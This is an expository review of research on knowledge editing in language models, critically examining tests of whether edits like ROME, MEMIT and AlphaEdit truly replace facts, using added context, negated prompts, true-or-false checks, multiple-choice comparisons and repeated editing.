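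Added text can also bring the original answer back. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Jiakuan Xie and colleagues call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to queries about the fact, but returns to the original when certain text precedes the query. They tried three kinds of text, all of which contain the original answer:

- A summary of up to three sentences from Wikipedia. After an edit that moves the headquarters of CTV, a Canadian television network, from Toronto to London, the prompt describes Toronto before asking for the location.
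- Repetition. After an edit that makes the BBC Tim Cook's employer, the word "Apple" appears ten times before "Tim Cook is employed by".
- A question. After an edit that makes IBM the creator of Internet Explorer 10, the prompt first asks whether Microsoft created it.

They report two measures, OM and OP. OM is the share of these prompts on which the model's output matches the original answer. OP is the share on which the original answer is more probable than the new one, the reverse of the pairwise criterion. The table gives OM for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CounterFact, in percent. PMET and r-ROME are variants of MEMIT and ROME.

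| Method | Efficacy (summary cases) | OM after summary | OM after repetition | OM after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 98.3 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| ROME | 100 | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| r-ROME | 96.6 | 55.0 | 64.4 | 40.5 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 94.9 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

AlphaEdit passed on every edit prompt, but the original answer returned in 72.5% of cases after the summary and 34.5% after the question. For ROME, the figures were 55.0% and 38.4%.

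Efficacy here is pairwise success, so 100% means only that the new answer always outranked the original. The printed formula reverses the two answers, presumably by mistake, since as printed 100% would mean that every edit failed. OP is only slightly higher than OM in most of these tests (OP is 73.6% for AlphaEdit after the summary), so when the original answer overtook the new one, it was usually also the model's output.

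The samples are small. The percentages in the summary columns are consistent with 59 edited facts and 91 prompts. If those counts are right, AlphaEdit's 72.5% is 66 of the 91 prompts, with a margin of error of at least 9 points either way. After the question, AlphaEdit and ROME differ by about four prompts, which is too few to rank them.

### How the original answer comes back

A model builds up information about a subject over its early layers, at the subject's last token. According to Xie and colleagues, the added text weakens the build-up of the new answer there, but the new answer still ranks above the original. The original answer comes in later, through a few attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer that each carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. These heads write the original answer into the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts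 the next token.

To test this, they ran each edited model twice, once with the added text and once without it. They then copied the internal state of one token at one layer from the run with the added text into the run without it, and let that run finish. Copying the state of the subject's last token made the new answer less probable, mainly in the early layers. Copying the state of the prompt's last token in the late layers made the original answer more probable than the new one, even though the prompt in that run didn't contain the added text.

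Next, they looked for the late attention layers that raised the original answer's probability and set their output to zero. Transferring the state of the last token then no longer put the original answer ahead. Finally, they set individual heads to zero, choosing those whose output, translated directly into word probabilities, gave the original answer more than 10%. The average probabilities after the added text changed as follows:

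| Model and method | Original answer, before → after | New answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, ROME | 57.2% → 35.6% | 16.5% → 20.7% |
| Llama 3, MEMIT | 56.9% → 37.4% | 15.7% → 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ROME | 57.8% → 36.5% | 11.8% → 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 57.5% → 32.4% | 12.2% → 26.1% |

These interventions are good evidence that the heads help to produce the original answer, which a correlation alone could not show. But the original answer remained ahead on average, so other parts of the model must contribute too. On Llama 3, removing the heads weakened the original answer but did little to restore the edit, since the new answer gained less than it would have if the lost probability had spread proportionally over all other answers.

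### Only cases that had already reverted

Xie and colleagues selected the cases in the first table by their outcome, so its rates do not estimate how often edits revert in general. They began with facts on which the unedited model's output matched the true answer, which ensures that the original answer was the model's own. They then edited each fact with ROME, added the three kinds of text, and kept only the cases in which the original answer came back. They repeated this with MEMIT and MEND and pooled the results.

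Suppose 100 of 1,000 ROME edits revert after a question. A dataset of only those 100 would give ROME a reversion rate of 100%, although the true rate is 10%. Pooling the cases from three methods brings each method's rate back down, but doesn't recover the true one. The final CounterFact set has 1,011 cases, and nobody can calculate a general reversion rate from it without knowing how many were tried.

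The selection means that every case reverted under at least one of ROME, MEMIT and MEND, so their three rates must add up to at least 100%. After the question, they add up to only 109%. If the later tests reproduced the earlier outcomes, about nine in ten of these cases reverted under just one of the three methods. So whether a question brings back the original answer seems to depend heavily on the particular edit, and not only on how strongly the model had encoded the fact.

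Some of the cases in the dataset were included because ROME failed on them, while AlphaEdit's results played no part in the selection. This should bias the comparison against ROME, yet AlphaEdit reverted more often after summaries, so it is probably more vulnerable to them, at least on facts like these.

### Recall or copying

The added text always contains the original answer, so the model may partly be copying from its prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that a model raises the score of any token already in the prompt, even a random one, an effect called contextual entrainment. In an example from *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), an earlier mention of Tokyo makes "Tokyo" more probable where the correct answer is Beijing. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) found the same effect in 26 models for whole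 sentences, including false ones.

Repeating "Apple" ten times would make a model more likely to output "Apple" even if it had stored nothing about Tim Cook. Similarly, anyone who had just read three sentences about Toronto might guess that a Canadian company is located there.

The experiments on attention heads don't rule this out. A head that copies "Apple" from the prompt and a head that retrieves Cook's employer would both produce the original answer, so switching off either would make that answer less probable. Liu and Chu attributed contextual entrainment to 2–4% of a model's attention heads and reduced it by turning those heads off. The heads that Xie and colleagues found may include some of these.

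A direct control would put a different wrong answer in the added text. If repeating "Google" ten times made the model answer "Google" as often as repeating "Apple" makes it answer "Apple", copying would explain the whole effect. If the model answered "Apple" more often, that would be evidence that the original association had survived. Xie and colleagues did not run this comparison, but two of their other results are relevant to it.

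Liu and Chu found that contextual entrainment weakens as models get larger. Yet after MEMIT edits on CounterFact, the original answer returned after the summary in 34.5% of cases on Qwen2.5 7B and 74.2% on the 14B version. With AlphaEdit, the rate rose from 53.6% to 72.6%. These increases suggest that copying is not the only cause, but the evidence is weak because the selected cases differed between models.

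The other result comes from work on unlearning by Xie and colleagues. They trained small Llama models to refuse questions about particular people or things, then used an optimizer to find strings of text that made the models answer again. These strings need not contain the answer. When the researchers removed the parts of certain heads' output that most favoured the original answer, its probability fell from 54.0% to 29.0%. These heads may therefore do more than copy, but the experiment covers only 50 cases, and the optimizer could have put fragments of the answer in the string for the heads to copy.

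Another way to separate recall from copying is to mention only the new answer. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) includes such a test, borrowed from earlier work on the robustness of edits. The prompt contains the new answer, an objection that it can't be right, and a request to think again. Copying would favour the new answer, but the prompt also instructs the model to change its answer, so a reversal partly measures how readily the model follows instructions.

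### Ordinary sentences before the prompt

Haewon Park and colleagues offer a less loaded test in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*. Their dataset, CHED, adds a single sentence before the edit prompts of 21,782 CounterFact facts. Some sentences name the subject, the original answer or the new answer. Others instead use a word that Wikidata links to one of these. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, one such sentence mentions FIBA, the international basketball federation. A language model wrote the sentences, with instructions to use at most 20 words in each and to lead naturally into the prompt.

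An edit succeeds if the model's next 50 tokens contain the new answer and not the original. The table gives the success rates on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent, after 1,000 edits with each method. CoRE is Park and colleagues' own method. The unedited column shows how often the unedited model met the same condition.

| Sentence before the prompt | Unedited | MEMIT | EMMET | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
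| None | 1.3 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 92.4 |
| Names the subject | 1.1 | 86.4 | 93.5 | 89.0 |
| Names the original answer | 0.4 | 46.4 | 78.0 | 55.4 |
| Names the new answer | 40.1 | 93.6 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| Word linked to the subject | 0.9 | 82.2 | 92.5 | 89.0 |
| Word linked to the original answer | 0.9 | 72.7 | 90.5 | 83.1 |
| Word linked to the new answer | 13.0 | 88.0 | 93.4 | 93.2 |

MEMIT's success falls by 44.5 points when the sentence names the original answer. These facts were not chosen on the basis of failed edits, so the vulnerability that Xie and colleagues describe is not just a result of their filter.

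The column for the unedited model also provides much of the missing control for copying. When a sentence named the new answer, the unedited model gave that false answer 40.1% of the time, up from 1.3%. On Mistral 7B, the rate rose from 1.0% to 32.6%, while naming the original answer lowered MEMIT's success from 86.5% to 50.5%. On both models, naming an answer changed the unedited version's rate nearly as much as the edited version's. The two shifts aren't exact opposites, because an edited model fails if it mentions the original answer anywhere in its output. Still, if a model returns to an answer it has just read, that is only weak evidence that the original fact survived.

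#### When the sentence only hints at the answer

Sentences with a linked word give the model less to copy. MEMIT's score still fell 18.2 points when the word was linked to the original answer. But context can suggest an answer without naming it. For example, the unedited model scored 13.0% when the word was linked to the new answer. Some linked words also contain the answer, such as "WikiProject Football" for football.

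Park and colleagues also deliberately chose distracting words, favouring rare ones because they tend to be more closely linked to a particular answer. When they used common linked words instead, MEMIT succeeded on 88.0% of prompts, only 2.9 points below its score without an added sentence. Ordinary conversation presumably contains both kinds, so 72.7% is closer to a stress-test result than to an average.

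They checked whether the linked word mattered by replacing it with a random word, and then by replacing the whole sentence with a random one. For this comparison, they examined only the first ten tokens of the output. They also repeated it with the sentence as a user's message and the edit prompt as the start of the model's reply. These are MEMIT's success rates for sentences written around the original answer, in percent:

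| Added sentence | Plain text | User's message |
|---|---|---|
| Word linked to the original answer | 86.5 | 73.9 |
| Random word instead | 88.2 | 85.2 |
| Random sentence | 92.4 | 87.4 |

The linked word itself lowered the score by only 1.7 points in plain text but by 11.3 points in a user's message, so a relevant remark seems to interfere with the edit much more when it comes from a user than when it appears in running text. Park and colleagues suggest that training on dialogues makes models give more weight to what users write. This result and the effect of the instruction on QAEdit suggest that the format of a prompt can matter as much as its wording.

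The length of the output matters too. With the linked word in plain text, MEMIT succeeded on 86.5% of prompts when the output was ten tokens long but 72.7% when it was 50. If the edits were otherwise the same, at least 13.8% of outputs gave the new answer first and mentioned the original later. Some of these mentions may be real reversals, but others are harder to classify. After an edit that placed Melilla, a Spanish city on the North African coast, in Europe, the model completed the edited sentence with "Europe" but then described the city as the northernmost in Africa, so the edit failed under the strict rule.

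#### Methods that resist the added text

EMMET appears to resist context best, but it badly damaged the model. The average score on five tests of general ability, from coding to common-sense questions, fell from 49.9 before editing to 7.4 after. A model may look robust in this test simply because it can no longer use context properly.

CoRE improves on MEMIT with less damage. When making each edit, it puts sentences about the subject, the original answer and the new answer before the prompt, and penalizes differences between the internal states they produce. This raised success from 72.7% to 83.1% on test sentences containing words linked to the original answer. The test sentences that name the original answer itself resemble CoRE's training sentences, so its score on those is closer to a training score. Even so, CoRE succeeded on only 55.4% of them.

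Other researchers have begun to adopt the dataset. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces another editing method, reports results on CHED alongside the usual scores.

### Recovering the original answer without naming it

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, avoided the copying problem by changing the edited weights instead of the prompt. They used a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that deletes some weights from an edited matrix and keeps the rest. The same mask was used for every edit made with a given method and model. They trained it on 3,000 CounterFact facts to make the original answer more probable than the new one, and limited how much it could delete and how far it could change the model's general behaviour.

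Holmov and colleagues then applied the masks to 1,700 other facts. Across three models edited with ROME or MEMIT, the original answer outranked the new one in 68% to 82% of cases, compared with 0% to 7% before masking. By a stricter measure, the top prediction matched that of the unedited model in 60% to 78% of cases. The masks deleted 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in the masked layer.

The prompts didn't contain the original answers, so the model couldn't have copied them. Training may have biased the masks toward common answers, since the 3,000 facts share only 236 original answers. But a mask that deletes the same weights for every subject can't store each subject's original answer. Most of that information must come from the remaining weights, so this result is better evidence that the knowledge survived than one where the prompt included the answer.

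Holmov and colleagues also argue that, on an ordinary edit prompt, late attention layers amplify the new answer so strongly that the model can't produce the original. Xie and colleagues describe a different role, in which late attention heads favour the original answer once the prompt contains it, but the two accounts are compatible.

The mask partly undoes the edit, however. ROME changes only one matrix, so it isn't surprising that disabling part of that matrix lets the rest of the model produce the old answer. This matters most for edits meant to remove private information from a model whose weights are public, because anyone could try the same thing. The result doesn't show how often the edited model would give the old answer without the mask.

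## Asking negated and true-or-false questions about the edited fact

Suppose an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. A model that answered "English" to every question about Darrieux would get perfect scores for efficacy and generalization, because "English" is the right answer to the edit prompt and all its rewordings. The specificity test wouldn't detect this, since its questions are about other people.

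In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues argue that this gap has hidden a basic weakness of editing methods. They compare editing to an adversarial attack, such as adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda so that an image classifier labels it a gibbon. The noise looks nothing like a gibbon and works only by exploiting a shortcut in the network. An edit also forces a chosen output through a small change, but to the model's weights instead of its input. The editing objective rewards "English" after the edit prompt but includes nothing about when "English" would be wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore suspect that many edits create only a link from "Darrieux" to "English".

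At least one earlier benchmark, EVOKE, included questions that could expose such a link. For example, after an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the model is asked when Microsoft was founded. On questions of this kind, Zhang and colleagues found that the edit target's average probability on GPT-J rose from 0.63% before editing to 33.45% after MEMIT and 54.15% after ROME. With ROME, the correct answer's average probability fell from 6.95% to 1.80%. When the question kept the relation but changed the subject, as in "Who is the founder of Amazon?", the edit target reached only 2.51% after ROME. The unwanted link is therefore mainly between the subject and the edit target, as expected from the shortcut argument. The usual efficacy score does not include these questions.

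### Four combinations of edit and question

Liu and colleagues tested for the link by adding "not" to the question, to the statement used for the edit, or to both. In each case, they counted how often the model's output exactly matched the new answer. The last column gives the percentages for MEMIT on CounterFact with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Statement used for the edit | Prompt in the test | "English" would be | New answer given |
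|---|---|---|---|
| Her mother tongue is English | Her mother tongue is | right | 98.2 |
| Her mother tongue is English | Her mother tongue is not | wrong | 69.4 |
| Her mother tongue is not English | Her mother tongue is not | right | 97.8 |
| Her mother tongue is not English | Her mother tongue is | wrong | 81.5 |

(The real prompts name Darrieux.)

The experiment covers the nine methods and four datasets from the earlier comparison of exact match with the pairwise criterion. All nine methods change the weights so that the last token of the subject retrieves something new. The next table gives the results on Llama 3 for ordinary, affirmative edits. Each cell shows the percentage of affirmative prompts, then of negated prompts, on which the model gave the new answer.

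| Dataset | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | Negated prompts, all nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 / 69.4 | 95.6 / 73.1 | 66.9 to 76.7 |
| zsRE | 95.5 / 87.0 | 94.2 / 87.5 | 83.0 to 88.6 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 / 60.0 | 91.4 / 53.4 | 52.4 to 64.9 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 / 6.2 | 65.4 / 4.2 | 4.2 to 8.2 |

For negated questions, all nine methods collapse on only three of the four datasets, although Liu and colleagues conclude that they collapse on all four. On Wiki-CounterFact, the new answer nearly disappears when the prompt contains "not", and with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it appears in at most 14.8% of cases. In the paper's table, these error rates are much lower on Wiki-CounterFact than on the other datasets, but the text says they are usually higher.

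They don't explain the exception. The new answer still outranks the original on 80.3% of the negated Wiki-CounterFact prompts after MEMIT edits, so some third answer must often come first. Exact match may also miss cases where the model gives most of a long new answer. The methods did fail on this dataset too when the edit itself was negated. After MEMIT installed statements of the form "is not English", the model gave the new answer to 43.6% of the affirmative prompts.

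#### Why "not" makes so little difference

The position of "not" explains much of this. The model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at "Darrieux" cannot depend on whether "is" or "is not" follows. MEMIT uses that state as the key for the edit. The affirmative and negated prompts therefore retrieve the same edited value, and only later computation can take the "not" into account.

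At the time of the edit, too, an edit with "is not English" has the same key as one with "is English". The two differ only in the value, which the method sets to make "English" likely after either "is not" or "is". Apparently, a value that works after "is not" usually works after "is" as well.

The negated edit about Darrieux says that her mother tongue is not English. That is true, so an ideal edit would leave the answer "French" unchanged. After negated edits, however, the model switched to the new answer on 81.5% of the CounterFact prompts. Guessing can't account for this, because in Park and colleagues' tests of added context, the same model gave the new answer on only 1.3% of CounterFact prompts before any edit.

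*The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related attempt at a remedy, which used AlphaEdit to write negated facts into models that had trouble with negated text. The models improved slightly on negated examples, but on one benchmark they got worse at ordinary ones.

### Unedited models also ignore "not"

Liu and colleagues don't report how the unedited models behave on the negated prompts. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether an edited fact is more resistant to negation than a fact the model learned in training.

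Language models have had trouble with negation for years. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) reported that most of the models it tested gave a negated question the same answer as the original question between 48% and 94% of the time. *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding* (2024) cites similar findings for BERT and GPT-3.

The best recent comparison comes from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, in which Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built about 105,000 pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation, such as "What is the capital of India?" and "What is not the capital of India?". For questions a model answered correctly, they checked whether its answer changed under negation. Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model Liu and colleagues edited, wrongly repeated its answer in 71.1% of cases. On sentence completions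 such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", which closely resemble CounterFact prompts, it did so in 86.5%. Current commercial models repeated their answers less often, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52.0% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 39.7%.

After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Llama 3 repeated roughly 70% of the new answers when the question was negated. Models seem to handle negation about as badly for edited facts as for facts they learned in the ordinary way. The comparison is loose, because the model versions and facts differ, and Yoon and colleagues used four forms of negation and an LLM judge instead of exact match. It also looks less favourable for editing in the Qwen family, where Qwen2.5 repeated about 77% of the new answers after MEMIT edits on CounterFact, while the newer and larger Qwen3.5 9B repeated only 47.1% of its own answers without any edit.

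Even so, the baseline considerably weakens the negation result. Liu and colleagues subtract the rate on negated prompts from the rate on affirmative ones and treat a small difference as a sign of illusory success. For MEMIT on CounterFact, the difference is 28.8 points. In the baseline, Llama 3.1 changed only 28.9% of its correct answers, so by the same standard most of what it learned in training would also be illusory.

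#### What happens inside the model

Yoon and colleagues also examined how unedited models process negation. In Gemma 3 12B, some attention heads that normally retrieve the answer attend less to the subject when the prompt contains a negation, while other parts of the model promote a default alternative of the same kind, such as Paris for a capital. In one of these heads, attention to the words that identify the answer fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model gave a suitable alternative, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it gave the same answer as without the negation. In those failures, the suppression was too weak to change the answer.

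Repetition was also more common when the model was more confident in its original answer. Edits usually make the new answer very probable on the edit prompt, so that answer should be hard to suppress even if the edit stores the fact in a fairly normal way. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports another cause. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, certain late attention heads promote the affirmative answer even when the prompt is negated. The paper calls these shortcut heads and traces them to pre-training, so shortcuts that bypass negation exist without any editing.

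MEMIT-LTI, one of the nine methods, adds Learn the Inference, which Zhang and colleagues designed to weaken the link from the subject to the edit target. On GPT-J, it lowered the edit target's probability on other questions about the same subject from 33.45% to 19.96%. Yet on negated CounterFact prompts with Llama 3, MEMIT-LTI still gave the new answer 66.9% of the time, compared with 69.4% for MEMIT. If that link were the main cause of the failures, Learn the Inference should have helped more, although the two results come from different models and datasets.

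#### What a pass or a failure implies

The negation test is poorly suited to detecting the original answer. Once the edit has made English her mother tongue, "French" correctly completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not". But a model that still stored French as her mother tongue could complete the same prompt with "English", which would be consistent with what it stored. A model could therefore give the new answer on a negated prompt whether the edit had fully replaced the original or left it fully intact. Since the same models nearly always give the new answer on the affirmative prompt, the most likely explanation is that the edit attached the new answer too crudely and the model fails to suppress it.

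A pass on a negated question can also mislead, because any output except the new answer counts as a pass. When Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with standard direct preference optimization, the model changed all of its answers to negated questions from the training source, but only 42.8% of the changed answers were the right type of answer. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* found one model that returned the original answer to fewer than 3% of negated questions. In its training data, 85% of the questions containing "n't" had no answer, so the model may have learned to treat such questions as unanswerable.

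A fairer test would start from a model that handles negation well. Yoon and colleagues' training method, which requires a stronger correction when the model is more confident, raised Gemma 3 12B's share of changed answers from 58.1% to 96.6% on questions from the training source and from 46.9% to 85.0% on other benchmarks. Nearly all the changed answers were still of the right kind. If that model handled negation for ordinary facts but not for edited ones, the edits would be the cause.

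### Judging the edited statement true or false

In their other test, Liu and colleagues join the edit prompt and the new answer into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and instruct the edited model to act as a strict fact-checker that replies only "True" or "False". The right reply is "True", so an edit that only makes the model produce "English" does not help it answer correctly.

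On Qwen2.5, MEMIT's efficacy on CounterFact was 93.4%, but the model accepted the edited statement in only 37.3% of the cases counted. These are the acceptance rates for two methods, in percent:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5, MEMIT | Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit | Llama 3, MEMIT | Llama 3, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 37.3 | 31.2 | 64.6 | 76.5 |
| zsRE | 48.8 | 47.3 | 64.4 | 70.9 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 13.6 | 16.8 | 60.9 | 65.8 |
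| MQuAKE | 14.9 | 16.8 | 32.8 | 33.5 |

Llama 3 does much better than Qwen2.5 on most of the datasets. After AlphaEdit edits on Wiki-CounterFact, Llama 3's acceptance rate was slightly above its efficacy of 65.4%, so the drop doesn't happen in every case.

#### Which statements count

These percentages leave out statements to which the unedited model didn't reply "True" or "False", and statements the model accepted both before and after the edit. Liu and colleagues excluded these because the original answers in the datasets don't always match what the model knew.

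The rule ensures that every success is a statement the model rejected before the edit and accepted afterwards. But it also lowers the score, because statements that went from "True" to "False" still count as failures. Suppose the unedited model accepts 20 of 100 statements. After the edits, it still accepts 15 of those and also accepts 30 of the 80 it had rejected. The edited model accepts 45% of all the statements, but the rule excludes the 15 it accepted both times, so the reported score is 30 out of 85, or 35%. Liu and colleagues don't report how many statements they excluded, so the size of this effect is unknown. It is probably small for CounterFact, whose new answers are false, and could be larger for zsRE, where many are true.

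#### Inconsistency without an edit

Unedited models sometimes reject their own answers too. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) report in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8 but replied "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". They also had each model write one correct and one misleading answer to each trivia question, then choose between them. Four models chose the answer they had offered as correct 80% to 95% of the time.

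This is not a direct baseline for the true-or-false test, because choosing between two answers is easier than judging one alone, and guessing would succeed half the time. Still, a fall from 93.4% to 37.3% looks too large to be ordinary inconsistency. The format may explain part of the fall, since the fact-checking instruction makes the prompt very different from the one used for the edit.

Li and colleagues also point out that a model can look perfectly consistent by approving everything. They avoided this by mixing correct and incorrect answers or shuffling the options. Liu and colleagues' test has no such control, and one of their results suggests that it needs one. On MQuAKE with Qwen2.5, EMMET had an efficacy of only 38.2%, yet the model accepted 74.1% of the edited statements. No other method had an acceptance rate above 16.8% in that setting. A model that had started to reply "True"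 to almost anything would produce this pattern.

#### From rejection to survival

When the edited model rejects "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", a natural explanation is that it still has French stored as her language. The rejection therefore comes closer to showing that the original fact survived than a failure on a negated question does. But the model might also reject the statement because the instruction to be strict favours "False", or because the edit made "English" easy to produce without giving the model anything it can use to check a statement.

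Asking about other answers would help separate these explanations. If the model rejects English but accepts French, the original answer has probably survived. If it rejects English, French and German, it may have lost the original answer or may just tend to answer "False". *RankAlign* (2025) similarly argues that, for unedited models, what a model generates and what it accepts should agree across all candidate answers, not only on the answer it generated.

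*Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) checked whether the original statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", counted as true before and after the edit. In many cases, it still did after a successful edit.

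## Making the model choose between the old and the new answer

The true-or-false test shows an edited model one answer at a time. In the study that measured log-likelihood margins, Gu and colleagues also used a self-assessment multiple-choice question (SA-MCQ), which shows the model its original answer and the new answer together and asks it to choose. In the two-choice version, option A is the original answer and option B is the new one. The three-choice version adds option C, "I am uncertain / not sure". The prompt tells the model to use its own knowledge and any information supplied, and to reply with only a letter. The test therefore needs no judge, and it took 0.88 minutes, about half as long as free generation.

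Gu and colleagues illustrate the test with the question of which fictional universe Superman belongs to. The unedited model answers "New Gods", which is a group of characters from the same publisher, and the edit changes this answer to "DC Universe". The edited model writes "DC Universe" when asked the question directly, but selects "New Gods" when offered both answers.

Surface compliance means that the edited model freely generates the new answer, as an exact match, but doesn't select it when it appears beside the original. The reverse case, in which the model selects the new answer but can't generate it, is called surface failure. In the three-choice version, a model that generates the new answer and then replies "uncertain" also counts as surface compliant, so the label doesn't always mean that the original answer came back.

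### Generating and choosing

The next table compares free generation with a choice between the old and new answers after 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which the model gave the new answer.

| Method | Generates the new answer | Chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 |

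AlphaEdit and RLEdit are less than 6 points apart in free generation and less than 3 with teacher forcing, but almost 38 points apart when the model has to choose between the old and the new answer. UltraEdit more than tripled how often the model wrote the new answer, but the model chose that answer only 3.6 points more often than before.

RLEdit's result also conflicts with its average log-likelihood margin. By that margin, the new answer is about 3,500 times as probable as the original when the model answers the question directly, but the model picks the new answer less than half the time when it is given both.

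#### Which edits the percentages cover

A reader needs to know whether the choice column covers all 1,000 edits to calculate a rate of surface compliance from this table. The paper's appendix states that experiments that don't separate the two groups use only surface failures. This can't be literally right, because the model selects the new answer in every surface failure by the paper's definition, so all the percentages would be 100%.

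Rounding suggests that each choice rate reported by Gu and colleagues covers only the edits on which the model generated the new answer. With 1,000 edits, every percentage with one decimal place is possible, but with only the 585 edits on which the UltraEdit model generated the new answer, a rate can be 37.1% or 37.3% but not 37.2%. The paper reports 15 choice rates after the first round of editing, five for each method, with and without supporting passages. All 15 are possible for these smaller sets of edits. If the rates covered all 1,000 edits, such a match would occur by chance only about once in 250 times.

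On that reading, among edits that passed free generation, 20.6% show surface compliance for AlphaEdit, 58.1% for RLEdit and 62.7% for UltraEdit. If the rates cover all 1,000 edits instead, surface compliance affects at least 30.6% of RLEdit edits and 21.2% of UltraEdit edits, because those are the gaps between how often the model generated the new answer and how often it chose it. AlphaEdit's minimum would then be zero.

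#### The effect of the "uncertain" option

Gu and colleagues write that the model chose the new answer less often after editing with RLEdit or UltraEdit than before, but in their table both methods score slightly above the unedited model. The "uncertain" option probably explains the difference, since in the same passage they report a marked rise in uncertain replies, which only the three-choice version allows.

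The table's results appear to come from the two-choice version, although the table doesn't label them. In a separate check with the original answer listed first, the unedited model chose the new answer 38.4% of the time with two options and 51.3% with three. The table's 33.7% is much closer to 38.4%. In the three-choice version, where the unedited model starts at about 51%, a method that makes the model reply "uncertain" more often could easily score below the unedited model.

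This explanation isn't certain. The table belongs to an experiment whose chart includes changes to and from "uncertain", so at least part of that experiment used three options. For prompts with unrelated passages, Gu and colleagues also describe both methods as slightly below the unedited model in a two-choice chart, but both are again above it in the table. The two-choice chart may cover a different set of edits.

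In the separate check, the new answer's share rose by about 9 to 13 points, depending on the order of the options, when a third option was added, even though a third option should take replies away from the other two. The percentage may leave out uncertain replies. If it doesn't, the extra option and its instruction changed which answer the model preferred, although neither contains any information about the fact.

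### Adding a passage to the prompt

Gu and colleagues then put short passages of about 60 words before the question. The unedited model wrote the passages in support of its original answer, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a larger model, wrote those in support of the new answer. Other passages were unrelated to the question or supported a third answer that wasn't among the options. These are the percentages of cases in which the model chose the new answer:

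| Passage | No edit | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 79.4 | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| Supports the original answer | 14.0 | 5.9 | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| Supports the new answer | 88.5 | 93.5 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| Unrelated | 17.6 | 69.4 | 21.9 | 20.0 |
| Supports a third answer | 31.5 | 53.6 | 36.6 | 30.1 |

When the model is given a passage supporting the original answer, AlphaEdit's rate falls from 79.4% to 5.9%, below the unedited model's rate. Gu and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly disrupt the model's original answer without precisely overwriting it.

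However, a passage can change the unedited model's answers almost as easily. One in favour of the new answer raises the rate at which the model chooses that answer from 33.7% to 88.5%, without any change to the weights. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had already found in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* that language models readily accept outside evidence that contradicts their memory if it is coherent and convincing. The prompt also tells the model to use the information supplied. A model that had completely lost the original answer could still read it in the passage and select it, so the fall to 5.9% is weak evidence that the answer survived in the weights.

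It is also doubtful how firmly the model held the original answers. Gu and colleagues kept an original answer as a "firm belief" if the model repeated it after reading a passage that supported it. This mostly tests reading, because the passage contains the answer. One such passage, supporting "Aubert" as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, describes "14Irene" as a radioactive isotope with a half-life of 2.1 million years.

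More surprisingly, passages unrelated to the question, such as a paragraph about a country house in Scotland when the choice is between two astronomers, nearly halved the unedited model's rate, from 33.7% to 17.6%. This 16-point drop is about twice the gap between RLEdit and the unedited model when neither is given a passage. AlphaEdit kept most of its advantage, which counts in its favour.

When the passage supports a third answer, it contradicts both the old and the new answer. With such passages, the edited models chose "uncertain" much more often in the three-choice version. Gu and colleagues call this a cognitive deadlock, but "uncertain" is a reasonable reply when the prompt supports neither the old nor the new answer.

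### Editing the same facts three times

The three-round experiment tests whether an edited fact can be edited again. In the first round, Gu and colleagues installed the usual new answers. In the second, they edited the same models towards false answers, such as Karl Ludwig Harding as the discoverer of 14 Irene. In the third, they edited the models back to the first-round answers. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model, given no passage, chose that round's target.

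| Method | First round | Second round (false answer) | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

None of the methods regained its first-round level. AlphaEdit ended 22.6 points lower and RLEdit 14.1 points lower, which put RLEdit below the unedited model's 33.7%. UltraEdit ended only 3.1 points lower, but it had gained little in the first round.

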